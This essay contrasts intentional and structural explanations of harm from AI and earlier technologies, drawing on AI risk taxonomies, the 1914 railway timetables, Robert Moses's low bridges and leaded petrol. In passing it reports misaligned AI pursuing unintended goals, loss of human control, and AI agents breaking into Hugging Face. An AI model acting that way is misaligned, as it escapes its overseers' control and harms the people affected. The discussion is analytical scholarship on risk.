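# Bad Intentions or Bad Structures: Explaining Harm from AI and Earlier Technologies

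## Two ways to explain a harmful technology

When a technology does harm, people usually look for someone to blame, such as the engineer who designed it, the firm that sold it, or the user who turned it on a victim. This habit leads to intentional explanations, which trace an outcome to what identifiable actors wanted. Historians and sociologists of technology have often looked instead at the market the firm had to survive in, the rules it worked under, or the other machines that had come to depend on its product. Their structural explanations trace an outcome to incentives, rules, competition or technical dependence that would push most actors in the same position the same way.

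The choice between these explanations affects how to prevent harm. Locked doors and a competent police force may be enough to prevent harm that comes from one person's malice. But if the harm comes from the position that person occupied, removing them leaves the position open for someone else to fill.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has complicated this old disagreement. A steam engine has no aims, so people investigating a boiler explosion didn't have to consider the boiler's intentions. But engineers describe some AI systems as pursuing goals, which makes the system's own goals another possible cause of harm.

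### The assumption and its three forms

Much of the writing on the dangers of AI assumes, roughly, that if AI causes serious harm, some actor will have wanted the wrong thing, and that the way to prevent the harm is to correct that actor's aims or keep the actor away from the technology. This assumption, which no single author states in full, combines a claim about causes with a claim about remedies, and a person can accept one without the other.

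The guilty actor may be a malicious user, a reckless or selfish developer, or an AI system with the wrong goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, covers all three. It uses "misuse" for people who deliberately employ AI to do harm and "misalignment" for AI systems that pursue goals different from what humans intended. It lists corporate indifference, meaning that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake, among the factors that make every other risk worse. It also has a category for threats that no single actor intended, which it calls systemic risk. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to combine these categories.

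People new to the subject tend to blame a malicious user. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained about this in the comments on Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that when he talks about AI killing everyone, ordinary listeners think he means that somebody will want it to, and that they still think so "even after the first 25 times" he has explained that he means a system whose makers did not want that. This is one man's impression, though another commenter reported the same misconception.

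Researchers on AI alignment corrected that picture by attributing the wrong aim to the machine instead of the user. Paul Christiano, then at the AI company OpenAI, wrote in a 2018 post that an AI system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This is the best-known definition of alignment, and it is usually called "intent alignment". A system that is aligned in this sense can still fail because it misunderstands the person or does the task badly. Christiano limited the definition to separate one research problem from related ones, so it is not evidence that he thought bad motives explained everything. But it does put what the machine is trying to do at the centre of the field.

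In a syndicated column, *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu shifted the blame again, this time to the technology's owner. He argued that talk of alignment treats AI as a kind of person and so focuses on the wrong target. In his view, any technology can serve good or bad ends, and "what ultimately matters is who controls it", with what objectives and under what regulations. As an example, he argued that no amount of car safety research would have stopped the driver who used his car as a weapon at the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia.

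The column centers on a thought experiment in which the danger that people attribute to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms humans at most mental work, arrives before AGI does. In the thought experiment, someone invents AGI in year T, and AI does not act on its own before then. In the year before T, AI is already extremely capable, and humans, whom Acemoglu calls Corporation X, control it. If Corporation X wants to destroy democracy, it can, and no safeguard inside its models will stop it, because Corporation X controls the safeguards.

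So far, Acemoglu's example fits the assumption fully, since the harm comes from a company with bad intentions. But he then argues that Corporation X could damage democracy without intending to, simply by enriching its shareholders until there is more inequality than democratic politics can bear. He adds that a rival, Corporation Y, would not help and might make both companies more ruthless. His argument has by then moved from intentions to rules and competition, and his remedy is stronger institutions to rein in technology companies.

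Other critics of the rogue-machine story start the same way. *Have we lost control over AI?* (Garzón, 2026) compares it to the story of Frankenstein's monster, which distracts from the doctor. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), from the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines* shifts the question from faulty optimisation to conflicts of interest over who controls AI's objectives. This approach can leave the assumption intact, since it may only replace one culprit with another.

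One premise of the thought experiment no longer holds. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Acemoglu was writing about systems that plainly did act on their own. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes his new diagnosis, "distorted intelligence", meaning that the agents did what their training had taught them, following measures of success that nobody could specify completely. Acemoglu still asked "Which humans? Whose objectives?" when people spoke of misalignment with human aims. Gans, also an economist, agreed that a human always chooses what a machine-learning system optimises. He added that a system can be both highly intelligent and distorted, which is what writers on AI safety had long feared. On this account, the machine has a wrong goal that a person gave it but did not want it to have.

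### Wanting, expecting and failing to look

"Wanted the wrong thing" covers several states of mind that lawyers and philosophers distinguish. Actors intend a harm when they are trying to bring it about, and merely foresee it when they expect it without aiming at it. They are negligent when they fail to take reasonable care against a harm they should have expected, even if they did not expect it.

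A stock example from criminal law shows the difference. A man puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He does not want to kill the pilot, but he is practically certain that the pilot will die. He intends the explosion and foresees the death. A mechanic who skips an inspection on the same aircraft may neither want nor expect any harm but can still be at fault. American law commonly places recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, between these two cases.

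Most courts would treat the bomber as a murderer, so the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it can matter little for punishment. It matters more for explanation. Someone who aims at a harm will look for another way to cause it if the first is blocked, while someone who merely expects it as a by-product will usually choose a harmless option if it is no harder or more expensive. Reckless or selfish developers are nearly always in the second group. Calling such a company ill-intentioned hides the fact that a different price or law might have changed its conduct without changing what it wanted.

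### How lists of AI risks use intention

People who classify AI risks often do so by intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the approach of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, groups risks by features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent". In misuse, the user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is a harm that the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks are the remaining harms, which "no human or AI intends" and which build up slowly enough that people have plenty of time to act. One example is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic work.

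They also define structural risks as harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The two definitions do not cover all the same cases. A war that ten governments all want would meet this definition, because changing one government's mind would not stop it, but it would not meet the other, because many people intend it.

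Shah and colleagues sort risks this way to work out which defences to build, since defences against a hostile person differ from those against a hostile machine. They acknowledge that their areas overlap and don't cover everything. They discuss structural risks for about a page and then set them aside because, they argue, these risks often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. That is a fair choice for a laboratory, but readers who treat the scheme as a complete account of the risks will get a lopsided view.

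The scheme also has no obvious place for a developer that intends harm or does not care about it, such as Acemoglu's Corporation X, because misuse and misalignment both mean harm against the developer's intent. The scheme's notion of an AI system's intent is weak too. Shah and colleagues count a system as "knowing" about any factor behind its output that one could in principle predict from the system or its training. A lending model that is biased against minority applicants therefore counts as misaligned, even though it is not pursuing any goal.

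The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relies less on intent. Experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. The systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The report lists loss of control over AI under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability, whereas DeepMind's scheme classifies the same scenario by intent, with the AI as the adversary.

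Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, offer a more probing scheme that classifies risks to whole societies by accountability, asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The question about unity is unusual. An earlier taxonomy assumed that the creators of an AI system share an intention, but Critch and Russell point out that where many systems from many makers interact, there may be no "creator's intent" to find. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Humans then reversed the damage, and no firm had intended it or was primarily responsible for it.

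Where one institution did create the technology, their categories range from effects that are bigger or worse than it expected, through "willful indifference", to deliberate use as a weapon. They illustrate indifference with an invented company, X-corp, whose automated testing finds that the user base grows fastest when users cause each other problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing, because nobody can interpret the testing system and no rule requires that anyone be able to. X-corp's managers have a bad attitude, but the harm also depends on the profits and the missing rule.

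*The AI risk repository* from MIT (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to count AI risks by cause. It extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and had enough information to code 1,480 of them. It classed 35 per cent of the risks as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. For the remaining 30 per cent or so, the original text did not make the intent clear. It attributed 42 per cent of the risks to decisions or actions of AI systems and 38 per cent to those of humans.

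These shares describe what people have written about AI, not how often each kind of harm happens. They also depend heavily on the coding rule. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", which merges intention with foresight. Harm from a product that a company knew would hurt some customers therefore counts as intentional, as terrorism does, while harm from a product that a company never bothered to check counts as unintentional, as a blameless accident does. The 35 per cent should not be quoted as the share of AI risk that comes from bad intentions.

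The figures also do not support the complaint that the literature ignores structure. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks cover risks from the interaction of many AI systems, but more than three quarters discuss social, economic and environmental harm, a category in which Slattery and colleagues include competition between developers and the failure of regulation.

### The structural perspective

The argument that these schemes needed a structural category goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). (Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind and co-wrote its 2025 paper.) At the time, most writers on AI risks divided them into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories tend to direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the tool or the system that behaved in unintended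 ways. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the two views by what would have to change to prevent the harm. Someone who thinks about misuse imagines a malicious individual with other motives, other incentives or no access. Someone who thinks about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, the danger largely goes away if one agent behaves differently. On the structural perspective, in many situations that change would leave the level of risk about the same. For an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

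AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that situation can also shape how AI is built and used. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The war that followed might involve no AI. As an example of the situation shaping AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which they trace to pressures on the engineers as well as to technology. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that his country preferred not to use autonomous weapons and would take them up only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

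The article's phrase "in many situations" makes a claim about frequency, but the article offers no measurement, and a handful of illustrations cannot establish the claim. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario remains to be seen. They contributed a question to ask about each case, and applied it first to a case that was a hundred years old.

### Railway timetables in 1914

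In a prominent interpretation of how the First World War began, Europe's railways were a contributing cause. To move armies of millions to a frontier, general staffs had to plan every train in advance, and the schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or risk chaos. Germany planned to defeat France during the weeks it assumed Russia would need to assemble its army. Each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not left less time to do this, so a step that Russian ministers could regard as a precaution looked to German generals like the beginning of defeat. On this reading, the war was largely the result of defensive decisions and uncertainty, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe put it, and the railways contributed to it even though nobody misused them and they worked as intended.

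Historians have argued about this for decades. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor put the railway thesis most starkly in *War by Time-Table* (1969), which argues that statesmen who meant to deter one another lost control because of their own mobilisation plans. The German historian Fritz Fischer had argued in 1961 that his country's leaders encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and knowingly risked a wider war for the sake of German power. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg later disputed Taylor's premise on the grounds that the men who ordered mobilisation at the end of July understood that it meant war, so the timetables did not deprive them of the choice.

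Historians of Nazi Germany have a similar dispute, and a 1981 essay by Tim Mason established its terms. "Intentionalists" explain the regime's crimes chiefly by Hitler's aims, while "structuralists", whom Mason called functionalists, emphasize a chaotic state in which rival agencies drove policy to extremes. Intentionalists accused structuralists of trivializing the crimes by explaining them without identifying a culprit, and the same charge recurs in the debate over AI.

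### A test in two steps

A counterfactual test helps clarify such disputes. An analyst first imagines that one actor had a different aim, with everything else unchanged, and considers whether the harm would still have happened. The analyst then restores the original aim, changes one feature of the structure, such as a rule, a reward or a technical dependence, and considers the same question.

In the railway case, the answer to the first step depends on the date. If Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor had been determined to keep the peace in early July 1914, they would probably not have promised to support Austria-Hungary in confronting Serbia, and there might have been no general war that summer. By this reckoning, intentions in early July mattered enormously.

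If the change comes on 1 August instead, the result is different. Something close to this happened. That afternoon a misleading telegram from London persuaded the Kaiser that France might stay out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The plan stayed as it was, even though the most powerful man in Germany now wanted something else. The episode is imperfect evidence, because a further message from London cleared up the misunderstanding within hours and the Kaiser let the original deployment proceed. Hermann von Staabs, a general who had once headed the army's railway section, published a book in 1925 to show that the army could have turned east. If he was right, the timetable constrained Moltke less than Moltke believed.

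The second step keeps everyone's aims the same but loosens the schedules. Russia can now mobilise against Austria-Hungary without wrecking a later mobilisation against Germany, and Germany can wait a fortnight without ruining its plan. If Taylor was right, the diplomats gain the time they needed, and the crisis may pass as earlier Balkan crises had. If Fischer was right, looser schedules help much less, because leaders who accept a war for gain can find another occasion for one. The historians therefore disagree largely about what would happen in this second step, and the test identifies that disagreement but doesn't settle it.

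Both answers can be yes, because an outcome can need two things at once. A barn fire needs a dropped match and dry hay, and taking away either prevents it. The fire cannot be divided between the two causes in shares that add up to a hundred per cent. If the war required both German leaders who were willing to risk it and railways that left no time for second thoughts, then there is no answer to whether the Kaiser or the timetables caused it. It is more useful to ask which cause somebody could have changed beforehand, and whether another person in the same post would have done the same. If almost any chief of staff would have given Moltke's reply, replacing Moltke would have done little to prevent the war.

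Both answers can also be no. When several governments each want a war, or several flaws in the system would each be enough to start one, changing a single aim or a single rule does not prevent it. A no at the first step therefore does not prove that intentions were irrelevant, since too many people may have shared them for one change to matter.

A harder difficulty is that people make structures. The German general staff had once kept a separate plan for a deployment in the east, but stopped updating it in 1913. On 1 August 1914 the lack of a current eastern plan seemed to the Kaiser a fixed fact, but his own officers had decided on it the year before. An investigator who traces a structure back far enough usually finds somebody's intention, and behind that intention there is generally another structure. In this case it was the alliance between France and Russia, which made a war on two fronts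 look likely. The test works only if the investigator fixes a date and says what counts as given on that date.

### Accident, misuse and blame

The test changes an actor's aim, so it doesn't account for negligence. Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks that the large majority of the risk AI poses to humanity's survival is structural, like climate change, and objects to sorting it into accidents and misuse. Krueger expects "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment", and considers this the default for any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. In Krueger's view, calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that they set out to do evil, but Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, on this view, are just somewhat selfish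 and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

Rohin Shah, who two years later became the first author of DeepMind's paper, replied that the words have the opposite effect. When a company deploys a product, people who say "accident" are often assigning blame. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible for them. "Structural" sounds as if the fault lay in the arrangement and no person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point and saw a rhetorical case for avoiding "structural", but still thought it was often the better description. Krueger feared that blame leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

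Part of the disagreement is about the word "accident." Byrnes observed that Americans call the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979 an accident, and that the presidential commission with "accident" in its title still assigned plenty of blame. Krueger later narrowed the complaint to the pairing of "accident" with "misuse," as if every catastrophe had to be one or the other. Byrnes agreed with that narrower complaint and gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries at war each tell an AI system to win, and both systems do what the generals want, but between them they kill everyone. Byrnes's definition of misuse doesn't cover this, and neither system disobeyed.

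Rob Bensinger, another commenter, raised a problem with trying to fix the vocabulary by using a harsher word. If the word is "recklessness", researchers will look for reckless feelings in themselves, find none, and conclude that the warning is meant for somebody else. The same would be true of "negligence", because someone's conduct can fall short of a standard of care without their feeling negligent.

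Shah and Krueger each gave a good answer, but to different questions. Whether Boeing deserves blame depends on what its managers knew, or should have known, and what they did about it, while whether blaming them will prevent the next crash depends on the conditions their successors will face. A company can be negligent under pressures that would have made most of its rivals negligent too. Those pressures don't excuse the company, and they remain even if it is guilty. Answering no at the first step of the two-step test therefore doesn't clear anyone of blame, because better aims might have changed nothing in a case where an ordinary inspection would have saved lives.

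## Robert Moses's low bridges and the search for a designer's motive

The best-known story about a motive built into engineering concerns road bridges on Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses (1888–1981) never won an election, but for some forty years he decided where many of New York's highways, bridges and parks would go. In the 1920s he created a public park at Jones Beach, on the island's Atlantic shore, and built parkways, which were landscaped roads, to take drivers there. In *The Power Broker* (1974), a biography that ruined Moses's reputation, the journalist Robert Caro wrote that Moses had told the engineer Sidney Shapiro to build the bridges across the parkways too low for buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, would then have to take slow local roads to the beach.

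Caro described the bridges as one of several measures. Moses vetoed a railway branch to the beach. Buses needed a permit to enter a state park, and Black groups found permits very hard to get. The park commission posted its few Black lifeguards to the least developed beaches. It also kept the pool at Jones Beach icy because Moses was convinced that Black people disliked cold water.

### Winner's two kinds of political technology

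The political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 paper *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* brought the story to scholars of technology. Winner rejected technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than people's choices do. But he also thought many social scientists had overcorrected by studying the society around a machine and ignoring the machine.

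Winner argued that the design of a technology sometimes settles a dispute within a community, and that a different design would have settled it differently. Moses's bridges are his most famous example. He called other technologies inherently political because they require or strongly favour a particular social arrangement. The atomic bomb is the standard example, because even a democratic state needs a strict chain of command to control it, whatever the bomb's inventors wanted. Looking for a motive in a design makes sense only where the designer could have chosen differently.

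Winner did not think that every harmful design had a motive behind it. He attributed buildings and buses that shut out disabled people mostly to neglect. He also described a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that was so expensive that only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. As far as Winner knew, nobody had planned this, and he blamed a long-standing pattern in agricultural research of favouring big producers.

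His best evidence of a motive comes from a Chicago factory. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who manufactured reaping machines, spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. McCormick was fighting the skilled moulders' union and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. An owner who cared only about castings probably wouldn't have kept them that long. Moses's bridges would also be evidence of a motive if a builder who cared only about drivers and scenery would have made them higher.

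### Joerges's objections

The German sociologist Bernward Joerges thought the story had become a parable that scholars repeated because it suited their theories. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), he could find only two sources for it, both interviews that Caro conducted decades after the event. One was with Shapiro. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed a low bridge while driving, measured it with a yardstick and found that it was eleven feet high at the kerb, not the fourteen he expected. Koppelman said that he "knew right then" what Moses had done.

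Koppelman guessed at a motive from the height of a bridge, and the fourteen feet he measured it against was a poor guide to what was normal in the 1920s. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Right of Passage*, fourteen feet was the minimum in the original design standards for the interstate highways, which officials wrote about thirty years after the first of Moses's bridges went up. The remaining evidence is Shapiro's account, and Glenn Kessler's *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges* (2021), a fact check for *The Washington Post*, found that Caro's endnotes give no other source for the order. Shapiro talked to Caro for about a hundred hours on condition that nothing appear while he was alive, and he died in 1972. He was a close and loyal aide in a position to know, and it is hard to see why he would invent the order. But he was recalling something from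 about forty years earlier, and nobody can question him now.

Joerges's second objection was that American parkways already barred buses, along with trucks and other commercial vehicles. The rule dated from the nineteenth century, when a parkway was a long, thin park for people in light carriages. Joerges knew of one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, which opened to buses after a long fight. He concluded that Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to.

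The ban also gave builders little reason to pay for headroom that no lawful vehicle needed. American civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, told Kessler that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had said they were low because of cost. Jackson's account is second-hand, like Shapiro's, so it isn't obviously better evidence.

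Finally, there were other ways to reach the beaches, since Long Island already had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads when Moses began building. According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the North Shore Bus Company ran several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach in the summer of 1937. This is evidence against the popular version of the story, in which the bridges sealed off the beach. It is little evidence against Caro's account, because he had written that buses used local roads and that the trip was discouraging.

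Joerges still called Moses a "structural racist" who backed policies that left existing race and class relations alone, and thought the same of nearly everyone in the East Coast establishment. But he also wrote that Moses never pursued explicitly racist schemes, which is hard to reconcile with what Caro reported about the permits. Joerges preferred to explain the bridges by taste, since Moses had each one fitted individually to its surroundings as part of an idealised countryside for motorists.

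### Can anyone settle what Moses wanted?

In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, the British sociologists Woolgar and Cooper (1999) warned against concluding that Joerges had cleared Moses, since that would imply that somebody had established what Moses really intended. They called the story an urban legend, a kind of tale that survives every attempt to debunk it. They argued that artefacts are ambivalent by nature, so there is no final account of what a bridge does or means. They added that Joerges, though he criticised Winner, was still arguing about intentions.

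In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) replied that Moses's intentions played no significant part in his argument. He said he had deliberately chosen revisionist historians to argue against theories that explain social order as the result of somebody's plan, and that his own version could also be told differently. He also defended reaching a conclusion sometimes, because people who have to do something about an actual bridge must agree on some account of it, and one that stays ambivalent forever is usually impractical.

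Joerges is more convincing on this last point. Even if nobody can prove a motive, some accounts of it can still be more likely than others, and parts of the story can be checked. He was less successful in predicting that scholarly citations of the story would decline. Pete Buttigieg, then the US transportation secretary, told it at the White House in November 2021.

### Campanella's measurements

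Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted the story. For *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017), he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State Parkway, the main route to Jones Beach, with 20 on three parkways in the Bronx and Westchester County, north of the city. Moses's designers had used the Westchester roads as their model. Campanella counted only arched stone or brick-clad structures that were standing or under construction when Moses began work.

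| Parkway | Structures measured | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Mill River | 6 | 3.13 m |
| Hutchinson River | 7 | 3.08 m |
| Bronx River | 7 | 2.94 m |
| Southern State (eastbound) | 20 | 2.73 m |

Four structures on the Southern State had less than eight feet (2.44 m) of clearance, compared with one on the other three parkways combined. Campanella changed his mind and concluded that Shapiro was right.

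Moses's bridges did measure lower than the Westchester bridges they were modelled on, by between 21 and 40 centimetres on average. This weakens the suggestion that he just followed custom. The Westchester builders also kept commercial traffic off their roads and had costs to consider, yet they built higher. We would expect such a gap if Shapiro's story were true, so the measurements should make people somewhat more inclined to believe him.

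The clearances alone cannot explain why the gap exists. An order to stop buses would produce low arches, but so would a tighter budget or a designer who liked them. Braverman's (2017) blog post, *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, reprints the figures and concludes that Moses clearly "didn't intend it for the masses", but the figures cannot establish his intent. Even if Moses did want to stop buses, the clearances would not show whether he disliked Black visitors or poor ones. The Manhattan Institute article notes that most of the people whom such bridges kept out in the 1920s and 1930s would have been white and working-class.

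It is also unclear whether the extra centimetres mattered to a bus. Winner wrote of buses twelve feet (3.66 m) tall, which would not have fitted under an average Westchester bridge either. Peter Shulman, a historian who objected to Buttigieg's remarks, told Kessler that buses today are about 3 metres tall but that he did not know how tall they were in the 1920s. A 3-metre bus would clear the average Saw Mill bridge by 13 centimetres but hit the average bridge on the Southern State. The bridges are arched, so there is more clearance in the middle of the road than at the kerb. Caro conceded that a bus could use the centre lanes, but argued that no company would run a service that could never leave them.

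### Why build a barrier against vehicles the law already banned?

The ban on buses is the most awkward fact for Caro, because it seems to make the low bridges pointless. In *Robert Caro Wonders What New York Is Going To Become* (2016), an interview with the website Gothamist, Caro recalled Shapiro's explanation. Shapiro said that Moses's side had legislation passed to keep buses off the parkways, but that legislation can always be changed, whereas it is "very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up". On this account, the low bridges were meant to keep buses out even if a future politician lifted the ban.

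The explanation accounts for the ban, and Moses could have had his own reasons for writing an old parkway custom into law. But it comes from Shapiro, who also told the original story, so it answers an objection to his testimony without adding a new reason to trust it.

There is better evidence of Moses's general outlook. In a 1945 speech to the Nassau County bar association, which Caro quotes, he told his audience to work out what sort of people they wanted to attract to the county, including "what income levels". He said this about twenty years after the bridges, so it can't prove what he ordered in the 1920s, but it does make the order easier to believe. Against this, Campanella points out that Moses gave Harlem one of the finest public pools of the 1930s. Moses's plan for Jacob Riis Park, a beach park in Queens, also included places for buses to drop off passengers.

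### The bridges and the beach

The counterfactual test gives different answers for the height of the bridges and for who reached the beach. Suppose Moses had been glad to see poor and Black visitors at Jones Beach. Custom would still have kept buses off the parkways, and his engineers would still have had little reason to pay for tall bridges. If they had copied Westchester exactly, the bridges would have been 20 to 40 centimetres higher. His motive explains at most that difference, and may not explain even that if Vollmer was right about cost. Suppose instead that Moses kept his prejudices but parkways admitted buses. He would then have had to justify a bridge too low for a bus, because it would have been an obvious defect. The custom of excluding buses explains most of the lowness, and it would also have hidden a hostile purpose if he had one.

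Raising every bridge would have changed nothing at the beach in 1929, because buses would still have been illegal on the parkway. The height of the bridges could matter only if somebody later lifted the ban. A change in Moses's wider aims would have mattered sooner, since he could have allowed the railway branch and granted the permits. Caro got the evidence about permits independently of Shapiro, from Paul Kern and Paul Windels, who had both worked as lawyers for Mayor Fiorello La Guardia.

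But some obstacles would have remained under a friendlier parks commissioner. In 1951 Moses himself reported to the mayor that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to Coney Island, which was already overcrowded. Joerges adds that few poor Black visitors came to Jones Beach even in the 1990s, when many more had cars and no politician was trying to keep them out. He admits that this may be only his correspondents' impression.

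In 1967 Caro and his wife, Ina, stood at the entrance to the beach's main car park and made their own count of visitors by race. They saw almost no Black visitors, and Caro thought, "this is what Robert Moses did". The count is good evidence that the beach was segregated in practice, but it shows little about the bridges, because most people arriving at a car park have come by car, and the bridges did not stop cars. Something else kept Black drivers away, whether the beach's reputation, the cost, or the places where Black families could live. Disparate impact law, under which courts consider whom a practice burdens whatever its purpose, exists partly because it is so hard to infer intent from a result like this.

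### Moses as a convenient villain

Some critics accept that Moses was a racist but object to how much attention he gets. *Robert Moses is Dead*, a History News Network essay published after Buttigieg's remarks, argues that many others shared his prejudice, though few had his power. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 paid for roads across the country, and hundreds of state departments and elected bodies routed them through cities, often at the expense of Black and Latino neighbourhoods. If planners think of segregation as the work of one man who died forty years ago, they are less likely to notice the effects of their own routine decisions. Joerges had similarly argued that Moses served as a scapegoat for a whole profession. He cites the writer Robert Fitch, who held that the Regional Plan Association, a private body with corporate backers, had planned nearly all the highways and bridges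 credited to Moses, and that Moses "simply poured the concrete".

This seems right for the country as a whole. Without Moses, other cities would still have had the federal money and the same kinds of officials deciding where to spend it. But ordinary practice can also serve a personal motive. 99% Invisible's *The Power Broker #10*, a podcast episode about Caro's book, responds to the point that low bridges were common by arguing that Moses took advantage of the convention to get what he wanted.

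When Moses was planning the Long Island Expressway after the Second World War, other planners asked him to leave a strip down the middle for a future railway. By Caro's account the city and state would have paid for the land, and Chicago was already doing something similar. Moses refused, and Caro says he had the road's footings made too light for trains. His reason may have been a dislike of public transport more than of the people who used it. Either way, the habits of the profession alone don't explain why this road has no railway, because other planners had asked him to leave room for one.

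## Leaded petrol and CFCs, two harms from one inventor

Historians still argue about what Robert Moses wanted, but there is little dispute about Thomas Midgley (1889–1944). Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), wanted to make cars run better and stop refrigerators from poisoning people, and he succeeded at both. In 1921 his team discovered that adding lead improved petrol. From 1928 he developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant gases that later thinned the ozone layer. He had the same employer and boss both times, so the cases differ mainly in what people knew. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but nobody suspected that CFCs were harmful until thirty years after Midgley's death.

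The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described this sort of difference in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. People may fail to foresee the effects of their actions through ignorance, because the knowledge doesn't exist or would take too long to get. They may make an error, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again. Or they may want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Merton himself and later writers often replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended", which blurs the line between a harm that nobody foresaw and one that a company foresaw but did not want.

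### Why GM chose lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then lights it with a spark. The more it compresses the mixture, the more work it gets from each gallon. But with the petrol of the 1910s, some of the mixture in a high-compression engine exploded on its own instead of burning smoothly. Drivers heard these explosions as a knock. They also wasted power and damaged engines, as Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. In 1916 Charles Kettering, who became GM's head of research in 1919, assigned Midgley to the problem.

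*Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) describes several remedies for engine knock that Kettering knew of. Benzene and ethanol worked but had to make up ten per cent or more of the fuel. In Midgley's wartime tests for aircraft, pure ethanol resisted knock best, but it holds less energy, so a plane would have needed about a third more of it. Iodine worked in small doses but was expensive and corrosive. On 9 December 1921, the laboratory tried tetraethyl lead, a few grams of which, costing about a cent, treated a gallon of fuel.

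According to Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, Midgley calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM could patent the use of lead in petrol, whereas anyone with a still could make ethanol. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, notes that GM also lagged badly behind Ford's Model T and that the engine of its flagship Cadillac knocked. Oil companies had their own reason to join in. Frank Howard, a patent attorney, had warned Standard Oil of New Jersey that a rival with exclusive rights to an anti-knock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". In 1924 Standard and GM set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, and the chemical company DuPont, which owned about a third of GM, became the largest manufacturer of the additive.

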